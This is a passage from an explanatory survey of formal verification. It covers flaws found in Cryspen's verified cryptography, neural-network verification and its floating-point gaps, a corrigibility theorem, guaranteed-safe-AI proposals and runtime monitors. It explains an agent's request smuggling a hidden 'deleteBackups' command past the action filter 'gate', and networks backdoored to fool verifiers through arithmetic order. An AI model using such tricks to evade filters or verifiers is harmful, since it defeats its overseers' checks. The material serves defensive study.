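Cryspen develops two cryptography libraries in Rust, libcrux and hpke-rs, and has verified parts of libcrux with a proof tool called F\*. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine of them in unverified code. One was a byte-order mistake that made decryption fail in the messaging app Signal. Another was a 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs that went back to zero after about four billion messages. The library then reused numbers that must never repeat, which lets an attacker forge messages with one common type of encryption.

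Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied for Cryspen that verified libraries do have bugs, usually in wrappers and platform-specific code. Bhargavan's example was HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified F\* code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, and users more often found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified C. Bhargavan added that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code and invited people to look for one.

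Kobeissi's company answered the same day in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which uses "CE Labs" for Cryspen. It reported three errors in the files for ML-KEM, a US standard for exchanging keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. One error concerns a function that expands a d-bit number x to a number below 3,329. The standard's formula and the one in the specification are

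$$\left\lfloor\frac{3329\,x+2^{\,d-1}}{2^{d}}\right\rfloor \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left\lfloor\frac{3329\,x+1664}{2^{d}}\right\rfloor$$

Adding half the divisor before dividing rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The divisor here is 2ᵈ, but the specification adds 1,664, which is the right amount for the reverse function, where the divisor is 3,329. For x = 0 and d = 1, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software overstates the error in writing that the two formulas disagree on every input, because for d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs. A one-line test that zero expands to zero would still have exposed the error.

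The specification also left out a step of encryption. In both cases the Rust code that people run was correct and the specification was wrong, so a completed proof should have failed. The third error was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. F\* did not reject it because Cryspen's build settings accepted the module's proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned the checks on, though Cryspen's status table listed the module as verified. This is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's statement that every change to the code must pass verification again.

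Symbolic Software has an interest in the dispute, since it sells audits and later released a competitor to hpke-rs. But anyone can check the formula by hand, and Cryspen has accepted several of the reports about running code. In its advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database, Cryspen credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the bugs it fixed. In a later post, Symbolic Software (2026) reported two violations of the ML-DSA digital signature standard, both of which Cryspen fixed in March, and a wrong specification that made some of libcrux's axioms about Intel processors false.

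Kobeissi counts the three ML-KEM errors and the false axioms as bugs inside the verified part. F\* hadn't checked the proofs that would have exposed the ML-KEM errors, and no checker can determine whether an axiom about a processor is true, so these bugs are not evidence that proof checking fails. They do show that code described as "verified" in a project's documentation may lack a completed proof. Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) also raises a concern about hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into F\*. If the translation changes the program's meaning, the proof that F\* checks is about a different program from the one people run.

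### Testing the boundary

Fonseca and colleagues drew on their experience to build PK, a kit for testing what surrounds the verified code. To test shims, PK runs small programs that use the shim without the verified part and check that messages arrive unchanged and that a server can recover its log after a crash. Meanwhile, another tool repeats and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and makes system calls fail. To test specifications, PK disables random pieces of the program and checks whether the proof still succeeds. To test verification tools, it supplies programs that should fail verification.

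PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, the assertion that could never fail, and a bug that made the verifier report success when a user interrupted it. The researchers built PK after finding these bugs, so 13 out of 16 isn't an estimate of how many new bugs it would catch. The method also works on other projects. Adding a false lemma to each libcrux module and running the usual build would have shown which modules F\* wasn't checking.

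The action filter `gate` also needs a shim, to turn an agent's requests into the list `proposed` and to carry out whatever `gate` returns. Another of Verdi's bugs is worth testing for here. Verdi's shim separated commands with line breaks but didn't distinguish these from line breaks inside a client's own text, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. Suppose an agent asks to read a file whose name consists of `notes.txt`, a line break and `deleteBackups`. The filter receives one request to read a file and approves it. If the shim then passes the approved request on as plain text, the program that receives it may treat it as two commands and delete the backups, even though the theorem about `gate` is still true. Sending the length of each request before its text removes the ambiguity.

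An engineer can test for this without involving `gate`, by sending requests through the shim and comparing what comes out with what went in. The tests should include requests that are very long, repeated or split into pieces. For the verification tools, Fonseca and colleagues recommend running the deliberately failing programs on the machines that do the real verification, no later than when developers build the version they will deploy. A verifier that works on a developer's laptop may crash on a server with too little memory, and the build tool may report the crash as a success.

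## Judging proofs about neural networks and plans for provably safe AI

The verified programs described so far were code, and each line had a purpose that a specification could state. A neural network is a long list of numbers that training has adjusted, and usually nobody can say what any one of them is for. Researchers therefore specify a network by its inputs and outputs. They choose a region of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that every input in the region gives an output in the set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write this as

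$$\forall x\in\mathcal X,\quad \psi(f(x))$$

where f is the network, 𝒳 the region and ψ the requirement on the output. The most common requirement is local robustness. For an image that the network labels correctly, 𝒳 contains every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel, and ψ requires the label to stay the same. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample, or no answer within the time limit.

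### A proof about two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero (a step called ReLU), and one output:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2$$

Suppose the output y sets a valve and must never fall below −0.5. Testing can't prove this, because there are infinitely many inputs. Interval arithmetic computes a range for each number in the network in turn. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The lowest y these ranges allow is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂, which is −1, and the highest is 2.

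The range from −1 to 2 is correct but too wide to prove the requirement. The network could output −1 only if h₁ = 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, and h₂ = 1, which requires x₁ to be 1. These conditions can't both hold, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for the two neurons depending on the same inputs.

One remedy is to split the region at x₁ = 0.5 and repeat the calculation for each part. If x₁ is at most 0.5, then h₁ is at least 0 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so y is at least −0.5. If x₁ is at least 0.5, then h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at least −0.5. The two cases cover the whole region, so together they prove the requirement.

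Another remedy is to treat separately the cases where a neuron passes its input through and where it outputs 0. If x₁ is at least x₂, both neurons pass their inputs through unchanged and y simplifies to 2x₂. Otherwise h₂ is 0 and y is x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can be negative, so this split proves the best possible bound, y ≥ 0. But each uncertain neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could need 2³⁰⁰ cases. Deciding such questions for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. The leading verifiers delay the splitting by bounding the output with linear functions of the original inputs, which preserves much of the information that interval arithmetic loses.

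### What the ACAS Xu proofs cover

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. An early prototype looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft and an intruder. It returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

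In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks, each of which has 300 hidden neurons. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. They also found a counterexample to one property. The third property, which is typical, covers cases where the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with the aircraft moving at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. In these cases, "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score.

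A network that violated this property would be alarming, but satisfying it doesn't mean the aircraft miss each other. They approach at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. The strongest advisory is a turn of three degrees per second, which moves the aircraft about 20 feet sideways in that time. If the two are at the same height, a network can satisfy the property just before they collide.

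To prove that aircraft stay apart, researchers have to model how the aircraft move after each advisory and how their new positions affect the next one. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran modelled this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight, but they still found collisions. The earlier proofs remained correct because they were only about scores.

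### The networks that verifiers could handle in 2026

Verifiers have since become much faster, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 of them with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. The 186 questions about ACAS Xu now have a time limit of about two minutes each. These are some of the networks in the competition:

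| Network | Parameters | What a proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The scores for a range of aircraft positions and speeds | How the aircraft move afterwards |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Every point in a box around known paraphrases | The language model that turns sentences into points |
| Image transformers | Up to 76,000 | The label, if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 | Larger changes, and images nobody has chosen |
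| Power-grid predictor | Up to 680,000 | Violations of grid limits near a known pattern of demand | Patterns of demand far from the known one |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label, if certain pixels change slightly | Every other kind of change |

The sentence filter shows how far a proof about a small network can be from the claim people care about. One version recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first converts each sentence into a point described by 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generate paraphrases of a question, draw the smallest box that contains all of their points, and use verifiers to try to prove that the filter recognises everything in the box. If a user phrases the question in a way the designers didn't think of, its point may fall outside the box. The proof would still be true, but it wouldn't cover that user's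 question.

VGG16, a 2014 network, is the largest in the table and in the competition. The competition includes 18 questions about it, which range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The main track has 24 sets of questions, each set worth up to 100 points, and α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400. It must therefore have scored on every set, which means it answered at least one question about VGG16. We can't tell from the total whether that answer was a proof or a counterexample.

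Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the calculation between two graphics processors and computed output bounds for a network with about 1.07 billion weights. That network had a single hidden layer, and the experiment measured memory use but did not prove any property of the network. Some openly released language models have a trillion parameters and dozens of layers. The competition's transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, have two or three layers. Their designers shrank them to make verification feasible, and these transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

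Language also makes the region of inputs hard to describe. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a verifier that can only run a language model and look at its output. To prove a property of every text up to a given length, this verifier may have to try them all, and a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments gives about 10⁴⁷ texts of exactly ten fragments. A verifier that examines the weights can in principle avoid this limit, as it does for images. But an image has a natural neighbourhood of slightly different images, whereas changing one word of a request can reverse its meaning. To prove a safety property, somebody has to define a region that contains the dangerous requests.

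Training a network to be more robust can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to make proofs easier, which labels 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, the label was correct and α,β-CROWN could prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would alter it. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the two figures fall to 57% and 35%.

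A verifier's "proved" result is also less well supported than one from Lean's kernel. The competition doesn't require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program could check, though the organisers hope to require this eventually, so anyone relying on a result has to trust the whole verifier. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, while the winner had one and Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Anthropic's Claude wrote Vibecheck over two months under human direction. Vibecheck's record is impressive, but it is a record of test results, and a proof is supposed to give stronger assurance than testing. An auditor who receives a verifier's result should at least run a second verifier with independent code.

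### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. Single precision, the most common format, cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217), so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴ (16,777,216). Adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ therefore gives 0 in single precision, but 1 in double precision, which keeps more digits.

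This is enough to defeat the proof about the two-neuron network. The following Python program adds one more neuron to it:

```python
import numpy as np

def valve(x1, x2, number):
    x1, x2, one, big = number(x1), number(x2), number(1), number(2**24)
    y = max(x1 + x2, 0) - max(x1 - x2, 0)
    switch = (big + one) - big
    return y - 10 * max(one - switch, 0)

valve(0.5, 0.5, np.float64)   # double precision:  1.0
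valve(0.5, 0.5, np.float32)   # single precision: -9.0
```

In exact arithmetic, `switch` is 1, so the last line leaves the network's output unchanged. A verifier that calculates in double precision also computes `switch` as 1 and proves that the output never falls below −0.5. In single precision, `switch` is 0 and the program subtracts 10 from every output.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard demonstrated a gap between proofs about a neural network and the running network's behaviour in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). They took image classifiers that a verifier could certify and adjusted an image's brightness until the certificate only just held. They then searched the certified region and found images that the running network mislabelled because of rounding. They also built a network that made another verifier certify something false.

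*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, where a verifier correctly bounds the exact function, from practical soundness, where it correctly bounds what the deployed network computes. Jia and Rinard's attack needs the verifier and the deployed network to use different precision, but Szász and colleagues showed that a different order of operations is enough. Evaluated from left to right in double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. They built networks with backdoors triggered by the order or precision of the calculation, so the same weights can behave well on one machine and give the wrong class on another, without any special input. They tested several well-known verifiers on these networks, and the attacks misled all of them.

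More careful arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this. Interval arithmetic can keep the exact answer inside the interval by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up. If the verifier also adds the numbers in the same order and with the same precision as the deployed network, its interval contains the deployed answer too. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, added from left to right, the interval is from 0 to 2. But if the verifier computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ first and then adds 1, no rounding occurs, and it gives exactly 1. On a graphics processor, the order can change from one run to the next. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and a neuron in a large network may add thousands.

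Backdoors require someone who wants to deceive the verifier. An ordinary network has no backdoor, and rounding usually changes its output only slightly, so a proof with a comfortable margin will probably still hold. But many proofs have little margin. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes the numerical differences as large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce. *TAO* (2025) lists other causes of variation in deployed systems, including software that merges several operations into one.

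The competition had the same difficulty in judging counterexamples. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample that broke the specification within a small tolerance, so the judges could have to mark both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it as correct. In 2026 the organisers fixed the software version and ran every counterexample with no tolerance on the input. A counterexample that works only if the output may be off by 0.0001 no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the implementation.

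Engineers can close the gap between the arithmetic in a proof and the arithmetic on a deployed machine in a few ways. They can write the network as a C program and verify that program, because the usual file format for networks doesn't record enough about how the computer will carry out the arithmetic. They can use fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have known limits. Or they can measure or bound the numerical error on the machines in use and prove the property with a margin at least that large. In each case the auditor needs to know which hardware and software will run the network, and a provider may change both without changing the weights.

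### A theorem about agents that accept shutdown

Some proofs about AI show how an ideal agent would behave, without starting from a trained network. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this for corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off.

In the simplest version, the agent has three choices: act at once and disable its off switch, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. Nayebi gives it five utility functions. The first is 1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative. The second penalises any change in the chance that the switch works. The third is 1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise. The fourth penalises actions that close off future options, and the fifth, which lies between −B and B, measures success at the task. The agent maximises

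$$U=\alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5$$

with weights that decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy certain gaps. Nayebi's first theorem is that the best policy waits, tells the truth, leaves the switch alone, avoids irreversible effects and otherwise pursues the task.

If the weights are 10, 6, 5, 4 and 1, and B is 1, the agent loses 20 by acting without waiting, because the first function drops from 1 to −1. By Nayebi's accounting, it could gain at most 10 from the third function, 4 from the fourth and 2 from the fifth. Waiting is therefore better by at least 4, a gap that Nayebi calls Δ₁. The theorem is not trivial, because it shows that gains from the other functions can't outweigh the loss from the first, but the preference for waiting comes from the definition. The hard question is whether anyone can build an agent with these utilities.

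Nayebi's second theorem allows for imperfect agents. A failure means that the agent doesn't wait, lies or causes an irreversible effect, and

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\;\le\;\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)$$

Here ε_model is the largest difference between the true utility and the one the agent has learned, and ε_ctrl is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. With the weights above, and if every irreversible effect gets the full penalty of −1, the gaps are 4, 4 and 2. The first bracket is then 1, so the bound on the probability of failure is ε_ctrl + 4ε_model.

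The limit rules nothing out once ε_model reaches 0.25. Total utility in this example ranges from −26 to 16, so 0.25 is only 0.6% of the range. To bring the limit down to 1%, an engineer could reduce both errors to 0.002, about one part in 21,000 of the range. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because the errors grow by the same factor.

To apply the theorem to a trained system, someone would first have to show that the system chooses its actions by maximising a sum of this kind. A language model trained in the ordinary way doesn't have five separate utility functions to inspect, so engineers would have to build them in. They would then need an upper bound on ε_model that holds for every possible history, including those that never occur in testing. The average error on a test set is much easier to measure, but it doesn't bound the largest error. Measuring ε_ctrl requires a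 comparison with the best possible policy, which nobody knows for a realistic task. Finding a better policy shows that the error is at least as large as the improvement, but failing to find one doesn't give an upper bound.

The definitions need checking too. The third function requires each sentence the agent can utter to have an exact meaning, given by the set of situations in which it is true. Nayebi assumes a finite logical language, which English is not. A further result, that people benefit on average, assumes an overseer who switches the agent off whenever the evidence they have favours doing so.

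Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, with each utility function learned to within a given mean-squared error. An average error is easier to estimate than a maximum, but the estimate depends on which situations the testers sample, and an agent's own choices may lead it into different ones. Nayebi acknowledges that the approach moves the remaining risk into data coverage and generalisation. The paper also shows that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility, although the question is manageable over a fixed number of steps.

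The proofs are ordinary mathematical proofs written for human readers. Unless someone formalizes them in Lean or another proof assistant, "provably" in the title means that a mathematician wrote a proof, and an auditor has to check it first.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and others, 2024) tries to account for how an AI system's actions affect the world, which proofs about networks leave out. It proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

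Suppose an AI system orders a drug for a hospital. The world model might be that the hospital uses at most 120 packs a week and that deliveries take at most three weeks. The specification is that the hospital never runs out. If the system always places a large enough order as soon as stock falls to 360 packs, the proof takes one line, because the hospital can't use more than 360 packs before the delivery arrives. The proof doesn't depend on how the system reaches its decisions. In an epidemic, however, the hospital might use 200 packs a week and run out less than two weeks after ordering, even though the theorem would still be true.

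Dalrymple and colleagues expected world models to be imperfect. A world model can include many possibilities, such as every level of demand up to 200 packs, and the proof then has to hold for all of them. This makes the proof more reliable but the result more expensive, because the hospital must now reorder at 600 packs and may throw away expired drugs. The specification can also allow a small probability of harm instead of none. With these choices, a vague worry about wrong models becomes a decision about which possibilities to include, but people still have to think of a possibility, such as the epidemic, before they can include it.

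### The dispute over modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach. Proofs work on symbols, and nobody has anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve the most complicated systems. Even with perfect rules, a prediction needs accurate measurements of the starting conditions, and nobody can measure a human body or a city that accurately. Guarantees about physical devices would also need constant inspection, because parts wear out and people tamper with them. Dickson expected rough guarantees over short periods at best.

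Steve Omohundro, who had argued for provably safe systems with Max Tegmark in 2023, disagreed. He argued that known physical laws cover everything in ordinary human experience, that engineers have precise models of fluids, materials and circuits, and that theorem-proving AI would soon make verification far easier. His most important point was that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be provably safe and refuse to use designs without a proof. An untrusted AI system could then propose a program, a machine or an action with a proof, and a simple trusted checker would accept or reject it.

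The record of verified software supports the point about design. seL4's developers kept their kernel small and left features out partly to make the proof possible. The proofs for libsignal and the open-source libraries also support Omohundro's forecast about theorem proving.

The point about physics is weaker. Complete fundamental laws don't give anyone a usable prediction of what a drug does to a patient. Scientists use approximations suited to each problem and check them against experiments. Those experiments are the kind of evidence Fetzer said a proof can't replace. Engineers often manage well with such approximations, as when they build bridges, because they add safety margins and avoid conditions they don't understand. That approach is harder to apply to an AI agent that does research or negotiates with people, which is useful largely because it deals with conditions nobody specified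 in advance.

Safety can be hard to prove even for software, where models can be exact. An engineer can prove that a program resists attack by specifying what it must do for every input. Proving that the program never harms anything else is much harder. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, so the proof would need a model of that database and of every other system the program could reach. The same is true of a machine that makes DNA to order. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that it makes only sequences on an approved list, but proving that those sequences are harmless would require a model of their biological effects.

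Omohundro emphasizes the more tractable half of this problem, which is protecting infrastructure so that attackers of a specified kind provably can't extract a key or take over a machine. This would help even against a very capable AI system, but it wouldn't make that system safe, and a system that secretly built its own equipment would be outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro accepts that hidden AI systems are a serious problem and expects the transition to verified infrastructure to be the most dangerous period.

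The two sides therefore disagree less about particular proofs than about how much of the danger such proofs can address. Omohundro's programme could remove much of the danger if most of it comes through software and devices that engineers can redesign, but Dickson's objections apply almost in full if it comes through biology, persuasion or badly chosen goals.

### What researchers had demonstrated by late 2026

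Small control systems come closest to the 2024 proposal as it was written. One set of problems in the verification competition has nine control tasks, each with a state of two to six numbers. For each task, the verifier must prove that a region contains no forbidden state and that the system never leaves the region, which is an invariant like the one for `gate`. The proof covers the network, the controller and a model of how the system moves. Another set concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor drone moving in two dimensions. The designers of this set replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, because verifiers handle the network more easily. A proof therefore covers an imitation of an idealised drone, and the errors from idealising the drone and from imitating its equations need separate evidence.

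The largest public attempt to carry out the proposal is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that check proofs.

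The plan changed because AI improved faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the programme had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because general AI systems would soon have most of the necessary abilities. The leading candidate for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall for connections between places such as power stations and water works. ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. A safer alternative to general-purpose access has much less effect if everyone already has that access.

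Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The thesis describes an open-source toolkit that many AI agents could use to build models and proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application. As evidence that the approach can work, it cites HACMS, an earlier American programme whose verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, among them a helicopter that can carry a crew.

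ARIA's own demonstrations were at an earlier stage. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. It was working with companies to build and test applications. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed many theoretical projects, some finished, and invited further proposals for verified security software. These are reasonable steps for a programme with more than a year to run, but the supply chain models do not yet guarantee anything about real supply chains.

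The strongest results of 2026 were all about software. They include the proofs for libsignal and for the test programs of 123 libraries, where the world model describes a processor and engineers can test that description against the actual hardware. In such projects, AI writes the program or the proof, and the theorem is about the program. This is close to Tegmark's idea of having AI systems export verified code, and it avoids most of Dickson's objections. But the guarantee then covers the software rather than the AI's behavior. For example, a verified firewall can keep an AI agent out of a waterworks, but its proof doesn't limit what the agent does elsewhere.

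Ammann accepts that the benefit still depends on how reliable and aligned the AI systems are. The thesis also notes that anyone who receives a proof from another organisation needs a reason to believe that it "actually pertains to the system in question".

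## Connecting the model to the system and weighing what remains

No proof can show that a formal description matches a valve, a sensor or a company's servers, so engineers have to support that claim with evidence from the system itself. Some doubt remains however much evidence they collect.

### Running the old and the new side by side

Differential testing means giving two programs the same inputs and investigating every difference between their outputs. Amazon relied on it when replacing the engine that decides whether a request may read or change a customer's data in its cloud. More than 200 services together call this engine over a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes a four-year project to build a verified version that makes the same decisions as the old one. The team wrote a specification and a fast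 implementation in Dafny, proved that the two agree on every input, and translated the implementation into Java with their own compiler.

The proof couldn't show that the specification described the old engine, so the engineers made the specification executable and compared its answers with the engine's. Purely random requests were nearly useless for this because they seldom match any rule, and both programs refuse requests that match none. Using generators that produce rules and requests likely to match each other, the engineers found 13 differences. They also proved 52 facts that should follow from the specification, such as that a rule forbidding a request overrides every rule allowing it.

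During 2023 the new engine ran in production alongside the old one, which still made the decisions. This exposed seven more mismatches, all due to errors or gaps in the specification. In one case the engineers had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the proofs, and the old engine, which kept them, sometimes reached a different decision. No mismatch came from the proofs or the verification tools. The eighth version of the new engine agreed with the old one on 10¹⁵ requests, and Amazon switched over in early 2024. Testing and validation took about a third of the project's effort.

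Two programs that agree on 10¹⁵ requests may still disagree on rare ones. If they agree on N independent samples, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 3/N of all inputs, because a higher rate would have produced at least one disagreement 95% of the time. At a billion requests a second, a rate of 3 in 10¹⁵ still allows one disagreement about every four days. For the comparison in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, which used 70,000 generated inputs, the limit is about 1 in 23,000. Both limits apply only to inputs that resemble the sample, so they don't cover the unusual inputs an attacker would look for.

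Amazon's comparison tested parts of the system that the proof left out. It ran the finished Java program, which depends on the unverified compiler and on Java's libraries. The proof assumes how those libraries behave, in about 1,500 lines of axioms. The comparison's main weakness, which Theorem's translation tool shares, is that it counts the old program's mistakes as correct. A company writing its first filter for AI agents also has no old program to compare with.

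Cedar, a newer language for writing access rules, relies more heavily on differential testing. Its developers proved properties of a specification in Lean, wrote the working program by hand in Rust, and use random tests to compare the two. This avoids having to prove the Rust program correct, but a mistake in it goes undetected if no test input triggers it. A mistake in Amazon's Dafny implementation would have made the proof fail. Chakarov and colleagues therefore claim higher assurance for their own engine, assuming that their compiler is correct. Fuzzing had earlier exposed several bugs in that compiler, which they fixed.

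### Writing the program in the proof assistant

Programmers can avoid a separate model of their code by writing the program in Lean, so that the theorems are about the code they compile. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) did this in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*. L\* is a well-known algorithm for learning which strings of letters a black box accepts, for instance only those with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. The learner asks whether the box accepts individual strings and then proposes an automaton, a simple machine with finitely many states. A "teacher" either confirms the proposal or returns a string on which it is wrong. Researchers have used this kind of learning to find security flaws in software for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

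Mascherbauer and Aichernig proved that the learner always stops and that its answer is never larger than the smallest correct automaton. These theorems require that some finite automaton describes the box and that the teacher returns only genuine counterexamples. The answer is also correct if the teacher never confirms a wrong proposal. In their demonstration, however, the teacher tests 500 random words of ten letters, so it can confirm a wrong proposal and the correctness theorem doesn't apply. A two-letter alphabet has 1,024 words of that length. If a proposal is wrong about just one of them, the teacher misses the error 61% of the time.

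The answer in the demonstration was nevertheless correct. Mascherbauer and Aichernig could show this because they already knew a correct automaton with the same number of states, and another of their theorems implies that the two are equivalent. Someone learning the behaviour of an unknown server has no such automaton. Because the program is written in Lean, the proofs apply to the code itself, but the evidence that the learned automaton matches the server still comes from tests.

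Users also have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime, where the tests of lean-zip found a memory bug. The project has about 2,400 lines, three quarters of them proof, and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Claude wrote some of the theorems and proofs, including the final correctness theorem, and the authors reviewed every change. The statements are fairly easy to check because they use Mathlib's definitions of automata and languages. The method is less practical for existing software, which someone would have to rewrite.

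### Checking the model while the system runs

Physical systems aren't written in Lean. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, remarks that renaming a proved file from `bouncing-ball.kyx` to `car.kyx` doesn't make any car safer. The files are for KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. Its ModelPlex method produces monitors, which are small programs that check during operation whether the system still behaves as the model allows.

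Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, explain the method with a water tank. A controller measures the level x, chooses a flow f in litres per second (negative for draining), and runs again within ε seconds. The tank holds at most m litres. The model allows a flow only if

$$-1\;\le\; f\;\le\;\frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}$$

and predicts that after t seconds the level will be x + ft. KeYmaera X can prove that a tank that behaves like this never overflows. The real controller can be an unverified program, including a neural network.

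Suppose the 100-litre tank contains 99 litres and the controller runs every two seconds. The highest safe inflow is 0.5 litres per second. If the controller commands 0.8, the level could reach 100.6 litres, so a controller monitor rejects the command and substitutes one that the proof covers, such as no inflow. Valves are imprecise, so if the real flow can exceed the command by 0.1, a prediction monitor rejects any command above 0.4.

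A model monitor then compares each reading with the one before. At 0.4 litres per second, the level should rise from 99 to 99.8 litres in two seconds. If engineers allow an error of 0.2 litres either way and the sensor still reads 99, there may be a leak or a stuck valve. The model no longer describes the tank, so the fallback takes over. A monitor that only checked whether the level had passed 100 would be simpler, but it would react after the tank had overflowed.

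Mitsch and Platzer build these monitors from the statement that some run of the model leads from the earlier sensor reading to the later one. This is exactly what a monitor should check, but the statement contains differential equations and is too slow to evaluate during operation. KeYmaera X therefore derives an arithmetic condition and proves that it implies the statement. The safety proof then needs only one more premise, that the readings satisfy the arithmetic condition, and the monitor checks this every cycle.

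The guarantee requires sufficiently frequent checks and a known limit on how far reality can depart from the model. Without such a limit, the tank could overflow between two readings. Engineers also need a safe fallback. Shutting a valve is usually safe, but stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a database may not be. Platzer describes an extension called *VeriPhy*, which uses a chain of proofs to turn monitors that assume exact arithmetic into machine code. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the approach to systems that sensors observe only in part.

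Monitors can also expose a bad model. In the bouncing-ball model, the ball loses no speed when it hits the ground, so a real ball violates the monitors. But a monitor can't check a quantity that the model omits, such as the time an agent takes to answer.

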